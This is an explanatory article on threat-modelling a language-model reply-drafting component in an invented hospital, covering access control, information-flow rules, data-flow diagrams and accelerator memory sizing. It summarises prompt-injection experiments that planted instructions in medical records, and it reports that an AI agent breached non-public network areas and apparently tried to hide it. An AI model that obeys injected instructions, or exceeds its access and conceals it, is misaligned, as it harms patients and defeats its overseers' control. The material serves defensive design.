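# Adding a machine-learning component to an existing system without breaking its trust boundaries

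## Trust boundaries, enclaves and the parts of a machine-learning component

A trust boundary is a line in a computer system where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, so the system needs a check there. A bank's login page sits on one, because anyone on the internet can type into it and the software behind it moves money. Engineers secure many systems by sorting machines, programs and people into zones, deciding what each zone may see and do, and placing a check wherever something passes between zones. The check may be a password, a firewall rule, a program that rejects malformed input, or a person who reads a document before it leaves the building.

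*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition of machine learning as "a set of statistical tools that analyze data to infer relationships and patterns". A machine-learning component needs hardware, data, software and permissions. If it joins an existing system, the people who drew that system's zones did not plan for those needs, and the component may carry data or commands past a check that used to catch them. The paper also uses a definition of vulnerability as any set of conditions that lets someone violate a security policy. The causes include unexpected interactions between systems as well as ordinary bugs, so a secure system can become insecure even if nobody changes its code.

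### A hospital with three zones

Consider an invented hospital. Its public patient portal is a website that anyone can reach and where patients with an account can write to their care team. Its clinical application is the program that doctors and nurses use on the wards. Its records enclave is a group of database servers that holds the medical records. The hospital has settled who may see and do what:

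| Who or what | May see | May do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Own messages, and replies from staff | Write messages through the portal |
| Portal software | Messages and account details | Pass messages to the clinical application and display replies; it has no route to the records enclave |
| Clinician | Messages from patients in their care, and those patients' records | Write notes, prescribe, send replies |
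| Clinical application | Whatever the logged-in clinician may see | Query and update the records enclave in that clinician's name |
| Enclave administrator | System settings and access logs | Repair, back up and restore the servers, but not edit clinical entries |

The system has three trust boundaries. The first, between the internet and the portal, requires a login. The second, between the portal and the clinical application, has a filter that accepts only plain messages. At the third, between the clinical application and the records enclave, the database looks up whether the named clinician is treating the named patient.

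The table leaves out the nurse's judgement because nobody designed it as a check, but it works as one. When a patient writes in, a nurse reads the message and decides what to look up and how much of the record to include in the reply. If a patient asks for a neighbour's test results, the nurse does not send them.

### Two meanings of "enclave"

The hospital uses "enclave" to mean a region of a network, for which the unambiguous name is "network enclave". The US Committee on National Security Systems (2015) defines an enclave in its glossary, CNSSI 4009, as resources that operate in the same security domain and share "a single, common, continuous security perimeter". A security domain has one security policy and one authority that administers it, according to the entry *domain* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. The enclave boundary is where the enclave's internal network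 connects to another enclave or to a wider network. The hospital's database servers meet the definition because one team runs them under one policy and all traffic comes in through one gateway.

Chip makers also use the word "enclave" for something much smaller. A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is memory and computation that the processor shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

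Network enclaves and hardware enclaves protect against different people. The machines inside a network enclave largely trust one another, and the perimeter keeps outsiders away. A hardware enclave protects data whose owner does not trust the machine that processes it, or the people who administer that machine. A hospital can have a network enclave without a hardware enclave, and it can rent a hardware enclave in a data centre far outside its own perimeter. The hospital therefore learns little from a supplier's assurance that a model "runs in an enclave" until the supplier says which kind.

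### What has to work, and on whose authority

Every check depends on hardware and software working correctly. The Committee on National Security Systems calls this the trusted computing base, the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" that together enforce the policy. Security engineers often use a wider definition that includes any part that must work correctly for the policy to hold, even if nobody built it as a protection mechanism. This definition is more useful when something new is added to a system. The hospital's firewall fits both definitions. The wider one also covers the code in the clinical application that attaches a clinician's name to each query, because a bug there would let one doctor read the records of another doctor's patients.

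People want the trusted computing base to be small because somebody has to verify it. MITRE's 1977 report on military computers, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, lists three properties for a reference monitor, the part that decides on access: every access goes through it, nobody without authority can alter it, and its designers can prove that it enforces the policy. The third property is the difficult one for machine learning. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* treats learned models as unreliable components and warns that many security properties cannot be guaranteed at the level of the model. If a design relies on a language model to refuse to reveal a record, the model is part of the trusted computing base, and nobody can verify it to the standard that the rest of the base has to meet.

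The usual way to keep a part out of the base is to give it little power. Least privilege, the rule that each part gets only the permissions its task requires, dates back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The paper's design principles also include complete mediation, the rule that the system checks every access to every object. The web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* calls complete mediation the core of access control today.

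*Security and Privacy* applies least privilege to an image-sharing site that uses a model to detect pictures of violence. The moderation software needs incoming posts and some user data. It has no access to phone numbers or payment details, which it does not need, so an attacker who takes it over cannot steal them from there. It may flag a post but not delete one. It also runs on a different server from the login service, so that compromising one does not compromise the other. This design requires staff to configure permissions one by one and manage the keys that identify each part, and an expired key can cause an outage. In practice, designers therefore often group several parts into one "trust zone" and accept coarser boundaries.

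Least privilege is not enough when a program needs two sets of permissions at once. The standard example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the systems architect Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The company's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory. A user who had learned its name told the compiler to write the debugging output there. The operating system found the compiler's licence valid and allowed the write, which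 destroyed the billing information.

No check had failed. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, and the compiler was allowed to write to BILL even though the user was not. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse output names in SYSX, but some users have good reason to write there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence its owners had given it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A program that is led to use its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them is called a confused deputy.

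Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities. A capability is a single token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics. A user without a capability for BILL would have none to give the compiler, and so could not make the harmful request.

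Hardy's remark about timing matters most for anyone adding a part to a working system. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler its licence. To notice this, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

### Which way data may flow

Permissions control who may open a file but not where its contents go next. For example, a nurse who may read a record can paste it into an email. Two families of rules from the 1970s govern how information moves, one to protect secrecy and the other to protect trustworthiness.

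The secrecy rules carry the names of Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, who began the mathematical work. Each file and each running program has a secrecy level, written here as *S*. In the model's familiar form,

- a program may read a file only if *S*(file) ≤ *S*(program);
- a program may write to a file only if *S*(program) ≤ *S*(file).

The second rule stops a program that has read secrets from copying them somewhere less secret. Together with the first, it keeps secret data from flowing to a lower level. At the hospital, a program that runs at the level of the records enclave may read a message from the portal, but it may not write a diagnosis into a portal page. The rules hold even if the program is malicious, has a bug, or is controlled by the wrong person. The military wanted this protection because it feared programs that did useful work while secretly stealing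 data.

Secrecy rules do nothing against sabotage. Ken Biba, who wrote the 1977 report for MITRE, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs consult it, and in a national emergency military logistics would depend on it. Everybody should be able to read it and almost nobody should be able to change it, and no single secrecy level achieves both. Biba therefore adds a separate integrity level, *I*, and turns the rules upside down:

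- a program may read a file only if *I*(program) ≤ *I*(file);
- a program may write to a file only if *I*(file) ≤ *I*(program).

Untrusted data then cannot flow to a higher integrity level. Text that a stranger typed into the hospital's portal has low integrity, and a patient's list of allergies has high integrity. A program that reads the text has to run at the low level, where it cannot alter the list. Passing the text through a chain of programs does not change this. If a program reads file *a* and writes file *b*, the two rules give *I*(*b*) ≤ *I*(program) ≤ *I*(*a*), so the last file in a chain of any length ranks no higher than the first. Biba also adds a rule for commands: a program may call another program only if the other's integrity is no higher than its own. Without that rule, a low-integrity program could alter the list by calling a high-integrity one.

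Biba calls this version strict integrity, and concedes that it puts many files out of a program's reach. The MITRE report describes two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The program can therefore lose access to files it needs partway through a job, and only a restart restores its level. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but it has to make sure that bad input does no harm. Most ordinary software works roughly this way. The ring policy is reasonable where a programmer can specify what valid input looks like and somebody can inspect the code that checks for it, but neither is possible for free text that goes into a language model.

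A single rank from low to high is too coarse for a hospital, which has to keep patients' records separate even when they are equally secret. The models handle this with compartments, which make each level a rank plus a set of labels. One level is "less than or equal to" another only if its rank is no higher and the other's set contains all of its labels. With one label per patient, a program that has read the records of both Mr Adams and Mrs Brown carries both labels, and the secrecy rule stops it from writing to a file that carries only one.

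Suppose one program reads a patient's message and record, then drafts a reply. Reading the record gives the program high secrecy, and reading the message gives it low integrity. Under the strict secrecy and integrity rules together, it may write only to places that are both secret and untrusted, which excludes the portal and the record. It could write to a folder of drafts inside the hospital that nobody treats as part of the medical record. Before a draft can go from that folder to the patient, someone with the authority to break the secrecy rule has to review it and let it through. In the hospital, this has always been the nurse. Every working system of this kind has had such exceptions, and whoever or whatever makes them belongs to the trusted computing base.

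### The parts that come with a model

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. Software repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the results are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights a little. The trained weights are saved in a file. Inference means loading that file and running the calculation on a new input to get an output. Training and inference both take an enormous amount of arithmetic, which an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), does quickly.

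A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it has no information about a particular patient, so builders usually surround it with two other pieces of software. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and copies the relevant passages into the model's input. The other piece scans the model's output for tool calls, which are requests in an agreed format to do things such as run a database query or send an email. The model only writes these requests, and the surrounding software carries them out with whatever permissions it has.

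Adding a model to a system brings other parts with it, as a diagram from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group that studies machine-learning security, shows. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic machine-learning system into nine parts, of which four are processes and five are things or collections of things. The paper tests this division on Google's neural translation system. The last column below applies it to a pre-trained language model that the hospital obtains from a supplier.

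| Part | Kind | Google's translation system | The hospital's language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Thing | Google's internal datasets, including Wikipedia articles and news sites | Text that the supplier collected |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Process | Pairing sentences in two languages, splitting words into pieces | The supplier's filtering and formatting |
| 3. Datasets | Thing | A training set and a test set | The supplier's sets, plus sample messages the hospital uses for trials |
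| 4. Learning algorithm | Process | Two linked networks, one to encode and one to decode | The supplier's training run |
| 5. Evaluation | Process | Scoring translations of the test set until the scores are consistent | The supplier's tests and the hospital's own trial |
| 6. Inputs | Thing | Sentences in the source language | Patients' messages, retrieved records, the hospital's standing instructions |
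| 7. Model | Thing | Millions of learned numbers, plus settings | The weights file and its settings |
| 8. Inference algorithm | Process | The service people know as Google Translate | The software that loads the weights and runs them on an accelerator |
| 9. Outputs | Thing | Sentences in the target language | Draft replies and tool calls |

People use "the model" to mean just one of the nine rows. Most of the work described in the first five rows took place at the supplier's, before the hospital was involved and outside all of its checks, but the result still crosses into the hospital in the weights file. McGraw and colleagues point out that a system trained on confidential data has some of that data built into it, and that outsiders can extract parts of the data through normal use. If the hospital ever trained the model further on its own records, the new weights file would therefore be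 as sensitive as the records, wherever it was stored.

The sixth and ninth rows have changed the most since 2020. Google's translator took one kind of input from one kind of source. The hospital's model takes three, which deserve very different levels of trust: a stranger's message, a medical record, and instructions written by the hospital. All three reach the network as a single piece of text. A bad translation had no effect until somebody acted on it, but software acts on a tool call immediately. Output from the ninth row can also feed back into the start of the system. McGraw and colleagues repeat a rumour that Google's translator was once trained on web pages it had translated. In the hospital, if someone files a drafted reply in a patient's record, that reply can come back as a retrieved document the next time the patient writes.

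### What the hospital wants to add

The hospital's nurses spend hours a day on patients' messages, and the hospital wants the model to draft the replies. A patient writes that her new tablets are making her dizzy and asks whether to stop taking them. The model reads the message. Retrieval software finds her prescriptions and recent notes, a tool call fetches her latest blood-pressure readings, and the model drafts an answer. A clinician reads the draft, corrects it if necessary, and sends it.

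The hospital's table of permissions doesn't cover this. The portal software is allowed to see messages but can't reach the records. The clinical application can, but only in the name of a logged-in clinician, and there may be none at three in the morning, when the message arrives. A standing account that can read every record, though easy to set up, would give the new component the same problem as Tymshare's compiler, because it would act on a patient's requests with the hospital's authority. The component would also be more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect, because a message can contain text that the model follows as instructions (a prompt injection). The hospital could instead tie each lookup to the patient who sent the message. The clinician would see the same draft, but the database would return only that patient's record, whichever record the model tried to look up.

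## Drawing the new data flows and finding the boundaries they cross

The hospital closes one gap in its plan by tying each lookup to the patient who wrote in. To find the others, its engineers can draw a data-flow diagram, in which boxes stand for people, programs and stores of data, and arrows stand for what passes between them. Security engineers use these diagrams for threat modelling, which means finding out what could go wrong with a design before anybody relies on it. The diagram narrows down the attacks they have to consider. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which analyses a healthcare assistant, points out that the diagram also shows where a defence can go.

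The engineers first diagram the existing system. They draw the patients, clinicians, administrators, portal, clinical application and records database, and connect them with arrows for messages, queries, notes and replies. At each of the three trust boundaries, they draw a line across the arrows and write down the check performed there. They also add the nurse's judgement to the diagram, because every reply depends on it.

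Then they add the component's parts, and it is easy to leave some out because a planning slide usually shows the model as one box. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) maps an assistant much like the hospital's, with five outside parties, seven programs, four data stores and thirty-three data flows. Only four of the sixteen parties, programs and stores (the user, the web application, the healthcare platform and the patient database) would exist without the model. The other twelve include the software that plans and carries out each step, a store for its intermediate results, outside services such as a translator, a repository that supplies new versions of the model, and a monitoring program with its own logs.

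Some arrows in the diagram depend on who runs the model. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, distinguishes organisations that train a model, operate one that somebody else trained, or call one over the internet, and warns that callers disclose information with each call. The hospital has not yet decided who will run its model, so its engineers draw the component on a server beside the clinical application, outside the records enclave, and add a dotted arrow to the supplier in case the model runs there instead. They cannot see inside the supplier's systems. For parts like these, *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) recommends that engineers record and justify their assumptions so that others can later find and challenge them.

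For every new arrow, the engineers ask who controls the source, whose permissions apply, and what check is made. One arrow carries a record lookup from the component to the database. Its source is the model's output, which a patient partly controls because the patient's message shaped it. The lookup uses the permissions of the component's own account. The database checks it by searching for a treating clinician, but this check fails at night when none has logged in. The engineers already found that gap using the permissions table, but they can now ask the same questions about arrows that aren't in the table.

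The analysis depends on where the boundaries are drawn. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat every flow that crosses a boundary as suspect and generally don't analyze the components inside one directly. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), which uses the same eight boundaries, assumes that flows within a boundary are secure because the components trust one another. This assumption saves a great deal of work, but it is risky here because one boundary in Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram encloses both the planning software and the store that holds users' prompts alongside patient data. They list tampering with that store as a threat, but under the general rule, a stranger's text that has crossed the outer boundary can move around inside without scrutiny. The hospital's engineers should draw a boundary wherever trust changes, even between components on the same server.

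### Four ways the addition breaks a boundary

The model needs a patient's prescriptions to draft a reply, so protected data must now leave the records enclave. Staff sometimes move such data by hand. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) reports one case. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026) reports another, in which a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records into a decision-support tool. Rules about who may open a record do not stop staff from moving its contents elsewhere. An approved component makes this flow routine, because every prompt carries part of a record and can leave copies in places the records database does not control.

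Outside content also flows into the model, which may take it as instructions, as Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns. The obvious source is the patient's message. Less obviously, the arrow from the records enclave, the hospital's most protected zone, can also carry outside text, because medical records contain letters from other hospitals and complaints in the patient's own words.

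In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) measured how often such text succeeds by planting instructions in a medical application that uses language models to write reports. The instructions were placed in the free-text fields of patient encounters and in a knowledge base of reference X-rays. Across five models, attacks through the free-text fields succeeded in 42% of trials, and attacks through the knowledge base succeeded in 31%.

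In the same application, a component held wider permissions than the people it served. The database and user interface had access controls designed for human users, but software that assembled prompts from several sources created paths around them. A single agent (a model that can make tool calls) had every available tool. Kearns's redesign divided the work among several agents and gave each only the tools on its own list. Attacks aimed at something outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing a tool, then succeeded 2.5% of the time, down from 21.7%, and none disclosed a patient's record. Kearns sorted the attacks by aim only afterwards and credits the redesign as a whole, so the figures do not isolate the effect of narrower permissions. Narrowing permissions also has a limit. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis in the report, which an agent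 assigned to write the report can do without extra permission.

The last kind of breach comes from keeping the component running. Its weights, libraries and updates arrive from outside, and its telemetry (automatic reports on how it is working) may go back out. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram, the arrow from the outside repository carries an update only occasionally, so engineers can easily forget it, yet a false update would affect every later answer. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security company NCC Group, warns that some formats for weights files can run an attacker's code when a program loads them. Inside the hospital, the monitoring software logs prompts and outputs, including pieces of medical records. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add that developers increasingly collect inputs for retraining, which creates an arrow from today's patients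 to the training data of a future model.

### Whether a model calls for new thinking

Engineers disagree about how much of this is new. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) ask designers to change how they view trust boundaries. They advise designers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider, and to include training data stores in the threat model. Much of the guidance consists of questions for a security review, such as whether the model trains on what users type in and how anyone would know if its outputs were wrong but raised no errors.

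Adam Shostack, who had led the design of a threat-modelling tool at Microsoft, replied a few weeks later in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The call for a changed view puzzled him. He took it to mean that designers should notice where their training data comes from and remember that a boundary lies there. That requires them to track every boundary, but he didn't see it as a change of view. He thought the question about training on users' input amounted to asking "did you diagram?"

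Microsoft described an attack in which someone adds noise to an X-ray so that a model reports an abnormal scan, and stated that the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and found that the attacker does need one. An attacker might well get a copy of the image and alter it, but to affect the diagnosis they would have to put it back, which requires permission to write to the store of clinical images.

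Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, still holds that data-flow diagrams need no extension to cover language models. However, the paper now offers a list of eight threats, including prompt injection and over-reliance, for engineers to check against the model's box in the diagram. They would use it alongside STRIDE, the standard list of six threats (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege).

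Brauchler argues that designers should treat a model on the diagram as a potential threat actor, rather than as something to protect or a tool that enforces a rule, as they usually do. This means denying the model anything they would deny an attacker and limiting it to what the end user may access. Brauchler concludes that systems containing a model "do not necessarily require novel security practices", since familiar access controls and output checks can enforce these limits.

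At the hospital, Microsoft's assumption of compromise matters most on the arrow from the supplier. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave poisoned training data to the supplier's contract, but a contract only settles who pays, and the hospital would still have a model that gives bad advice about certain drugs. If the hospital later trains a model on clinicians' corrections, patients' messages will enter its training data and the question about users' input will apply. The 2019 guidance helps less with the midnight lookup. It rightly covers whether a model can output sensitive data, but where to put the check only becomes clear once somebody draws the arrow to the database.

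Shostack's full set of boundaries does include that arrow. The difficulty is inside the model's box, where the patient's message, the record and the hospital's instructions all arrive. An engineer can read ordinary code to see which input affects which output. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, so the hospital has to assume that whoever controls the least trusted incoming arrow may control every outgoing one. Biba's low-water mark policy already applies this assumption to any program.

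Brauchler's rule gives the quickest answers. The hospital would not let a patient query arbitrary records, so the component may not either. Taken literally, though, the rule forbids too much. The hospital's patients may not see their own records, so a component with a patient's permissions could not look up the prescription the patient is asking about. The engineers therefore have to treat reading and output separately. The component may read the record of the patient who sent the message, although that patient may not, provided that its output goes only to a clinician.

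The rule also covers a model that misbehaves without any attacker. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia in the summer of 2026 breached non-public parts of a government network and appeared to try to hide what it had done. An engineer who considered only outside attackers would not have drawn an arrow from the agent to those parts of the network.

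On balance, Shostack is right that the old kind of diagram is enough to find the boundaries. But whoever fills it in needs to distrust the model, as Brauchler does, to answer the questions about source and permissions correctly.

### Failures that need no attacker

An engineer can know who controls every data flow and still miss problems that arise when no one intends harm. McGraw and colleagues list ten system-wide risks, which appear only when a machine-learning component operates within a larger system. Two of them apply directly to drafting replies.

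People who are overconfident in a model's output stop examining it, which also makes them less likely to notice an attack. Suppose the hospital's component drafts 400 replies a day and one in 200 contains a serious error, which makes two a day. Clinicians who catch nine errors in ten let one through every five days. After months of good drafts they may skim, and if they catch only half, one goes out every day. The diagram still shows a clinician's review on the arrow, and neither the model nor any permission has changed, but five times as many serious errors get through.

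The other is error propagation, in which a mistake comes to be treated as fact as it moves through the system. Suppose a draft reply gives a patient's dose as 10 milligrams when it is 5. A tired clinician approves the reply, and it goes into the record. The figure then looks like any other entry, and a referral letter, a pharmacy program or the next draft may use it. McGraw and colleagues warn that people who evaluate the learned component in isolation can miss the harm from such errors, because it occurs further along. A test of the hospital's model alone would count one wrong draft but none of the later uses of the wrong dose.

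Other entries on the list would apply if the hospital gave the component more to do. If it flagged too many messages as urgent, nurses would start to ignore the flags. If nurses stopped sorting messages themselves, a server failure could leave the hospital with nobody practised at sorting them. Staff might also trust the tool too little, abandoning it after one well-publicised error even though it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

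Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram cannot show any of this, because they assume that the model's outputs are trustworthy and put over-reliance out of scope. Microsoft's newer guidance requires a threat model to cover over-reliance and accidental misuse. That is the better choice for a hospital, because a report that is wrong by accident looks like a normal one, just as Kearns observes of an altered report.

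### Where two surveys draw the lines

Published schemes can help engineers check their own lines. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey written with Sajad Homayoun, singles out two boundaries around an agent. One lies where outside content enters the model's input, and the other where the model's output reaches software that will act on it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, study models that companies sell as cloud services and draw five. Their boundaries separate

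- the caller from the service;
- customers who share the same machines;
- instructions, user input and outside text within the model's input;
- the customer from the provider;
- the provider from its own suppliers.

The longer list suits a hospital that rents, because it shares machines with strangers and has to trust a provider. Those risks shrink or disappear if the hospital runs the model itself. Zhou and colleagues also found that a customer cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's cooperation, so a hospital that rents would have to negotiate those protections before signing. The boundary within the input exists wherever the model runs, but Zhou and colleagues note that current models have no point at which anyone could enforce it. An engineer can draw this boundary but has to put the checks on the data flows around it.

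Dehghantanha's two boundaries are easier to apply but seem inconsistent. The survey treats the model as an untrusted generator of code, whose output other software must validate, but places its weights in the trusted computing base. Both can be right, depending on what the hospital wants to protect. If the database enforces the limit on lookups, the hospital does not have to trust the model to keep other patients' records secret. It does have to trust the model for the medical accuracy of a draft, unless somebody checks the content independently. In Kearns's results, the redesign likewise almost stopped attacks outside the task but did little about false diagnoses.

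The survey also contrasts hostile outside content with vetted collections behind access controls. The hospital's records are vetted, but they still contain text that patients and outsiders wrote. Neither survey draws a boundary between a draft and the clinician who approves it, which is where overconfidence causes harm.

### The hospital's new flows

With the component beside the clinical application, the engineers' questions produce the following table. "Clinical zone" means the machines that run the clinical application.

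| New flow | Boundary crossed | Who controls the source | Whose permissions apply | Existing check | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's message to the component | Portal to clinical zone | Anyone logged in as the patient | The patient's | Filter that accepts only plain messages | A label that keeps the text marked as untrusted |
| Record lookup | Clinical zone to records enclave | The model and, through it, the patient | The component's own account | Search for a treating clinician, which fails when none has logged in | A limit to the sender's own record |
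| Record contents to the component | Records enclave to clinical zone | Staff, other hospitals and the patient | The component's own account | None after the lookup succeeds | A limit to the fields a reply needs, and an untrusted label on free text |
| Draft to the clinician | Untrusted text to a medical decision | Whoever wrote any part of the prompt | Write access to the drafts folder only | The clinician's review | The source of each statement beside the draft, and a measure of how many errors reviewers catch |
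| Sent reply into the record | Clinical zone to records enclave | The model and the clinician | The clinician's | Search for a treating clinician | A mark that a model drafted the text |
| Weights, libraries and updates | Supplier to hospital | The supplier and its own suppliers | The account that installs software | Ordinary software approval, if it covers model files | Proof of where the file came from, and a trial of each new version |
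| Prompts and outputs to the monitoring log | Clinical zone to log store | The component | Those of everyone who can read the log | None | The access rules that apply to records |
| Usage and crash reports | Hospital to supplier | The authors of the libraries | Whatever the server may contact | Firewall, if it restricts outgoing traffic | A block on any connection that is not on the diagram |
| Prompts, if the model runs at the supplier | Hospital to supplier | The component | The supplier's staff and systems | None | Limits on what the supplier can read and keep |

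The old diagram showed no boundary between the hospital and its suppliers, although updates to the database software must have crossed one for years. This supports Shostack's view, because the boundary was always there and the hospital had not tracked it.

Some of the gaps can be closed reliably. For example, a database can enforce the limit on lookups no matter how persuasive the patient's message is. The review of drafts cannot be guaranteed in this way because it depends on people's attention, so the hospital can only support and measure it.

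In its newer guidance, Microsoft suggests deciding what to fix first by ranking threats by impact alone, and using likelihood only to choose the kind of response. Its reason is that a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. At 400 drafts a day, the hospital would see such a failure about once in seven years. But an attacker who finds a message that works will cause the failure deliberately, so the hospital should not use a low accidental rate to justify leaving the lookup open.

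### An arrow nobody drew

A diagram shows only the flows that somebody thought of. Bettelheim reports that in a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a digital security company, 72% said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from IT. Imprivata has an interest in the problem looking large, but even a much lower figure would mean many hospitals have flows missing from their diagrams.

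A hospital in Ontario found an unexpected data flow in September 2024, described in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). A physician had left the hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of an online meeting about liver patients never removed the physician from the invitation. The invitation had gone to a personal email address, against hospital policy, so it stayed in the physician's personal calendar. More than a year later, the physician installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool, on a personal device. The tool found the meeting in the calendar, joined it and recorded the doctors as they discussed seven patients by name, with their diagnoses and treatment.

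The hospital learned of the flow because the tool emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to all 65 people on the invitation. If it had emailed only its account holder, the staff would not have received anything to alert them. If anyone had drawn an arrow out of the meeting and asked the engineers' three questions about it, they would have found the weakness earlier. The former physician controlled the device at the other end, the permission was an old calendar entry, and there was no check.

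Afterwards the hospital blocked transcription tools on its own network, updated its training and told staff to look for unapproved tools in the participant list. The network block would not have stopped this recording, because the tool ran for someone who no longer worked there. The commissioner's office recommended controlling the data flow itself with a virtual lobby, where the host has to admit each participant by hand. It also recommended an audit of how the hospital withdraws access, including calendar invitations, when people leave.

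By then the hospital could no longer control much of the information. Fifty-three of the email's addressees confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other twelve appeared to have left. The hospital had asked the former physician to request deletion from Otter.ai, but the physician did not reply.

The hospital with the drafting component can find flows missing from its diagram sooner if its firewall blocks every outgoing connection that the diagram doesn't show. For example, if a library tries to send a crash report containing a patient's message, the connection will fail and the firewall will log it. An engineer can then decide whether that flow should exist.

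## Working out the computing the model needs and where it can run

The hospital's engineers designed the component to run on a server beside the clinical application before they knew whether a server there could run it. A language model may need more memory than any of the hospital's accelerators has. The way the hospital makes up the shortage determines which machines will hold parts of patients' records and who owns those machines. The engineers can estimate how much memory a model needs from a few numbers that suppliers publish with it.

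### Memory and arithmetic

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. Each token passes through a series of stages called layers. In each layer, the model compares the newest token with the earlier ones to determine how much each earlier one matters. To avoid repeating calculations, the software saves two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key used in the comparison and a value that holds what the token contributes to the result. These lists form the attention cache, often called the KV cache. A layer makes several comparisons side by side, and each separately stored set of keys and values is called a key-value head.

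Three formulas give the load:

- weight memory = parameters × bytes per parameter;
- attention-cache memory = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens per request × simultaneous requests;
- arithmetic per token ≈ 2 × parameters.

Parameters are the learned weights, and head size is the length of each list. The 2 in the cache formula is for the key and the value, and the 2 in the arithmetic formula is for one multiplication and one addition per weight.

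*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) applies the formulas to Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, the weights take up 140 GB. Each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes to the cache. Suppose the hospital allows 32,000 tokens per request, enough for a patient's message and a long extract from the record. One request then needs about 10.5 GB of cache. Eight at once need about 84 GB, which brings the total with the weights to about 224 GB.

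The cache formula is accurate in practice. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) compared its predictions with the memory a server used for 40 requests to a 36-layer model. The median request used 0.19% more memory than predicted, and none used over 1% more. However, the server handled only one request at a time, and *Minima-KV* (2026) notes that real allocations also include padding, a reserve and temporary workspace. The engineers should leave some memory free for these.

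It is easy to overestimate the memory a model needs for its key-value cache by counting all its attention heads. Llama-3-70B has 64 attention heads, but they share 8 sets of keys and values. For a single request of 128,000 tokens, *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates 336 GB when counting all 64 heads and 42 GB when counting only the 8 shared sets. A hospital that made this mistake might conclude that it could not run the model itself and had to send its records to an outside provider.

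Cache size also varies between models far more than their parameter counts suggest. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found that the cache per million tokens varied about 160-fold across 15 designs. In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, so each token adds 65,536 bytes, a fifth of what it adds in Llama-3-70B. The engineers therefore have to calculate the cache size from the configuration of the model they plan to run.

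### Fitting the model onto accelerators

NVIDIA's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025) datasheet describes a card with 96 GB of memory that a hospital could put in an ordinary server. The table shows how many of these cards it would need for eight requests of 32,000 tokens.

| Model and number format | Weights | Cache | Total | 96 GB cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, all 16-bit | 140 GB | 84 GB | 224 GB | 4 |
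| The same, with 4-bit weights | 35 GB | 84 GB | 119 GB | 2 |
| The same, with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache | 35 GB | 42 GB | 77 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, all 16-bit | 54 GB | 17 GB | 71 GB | 1 |

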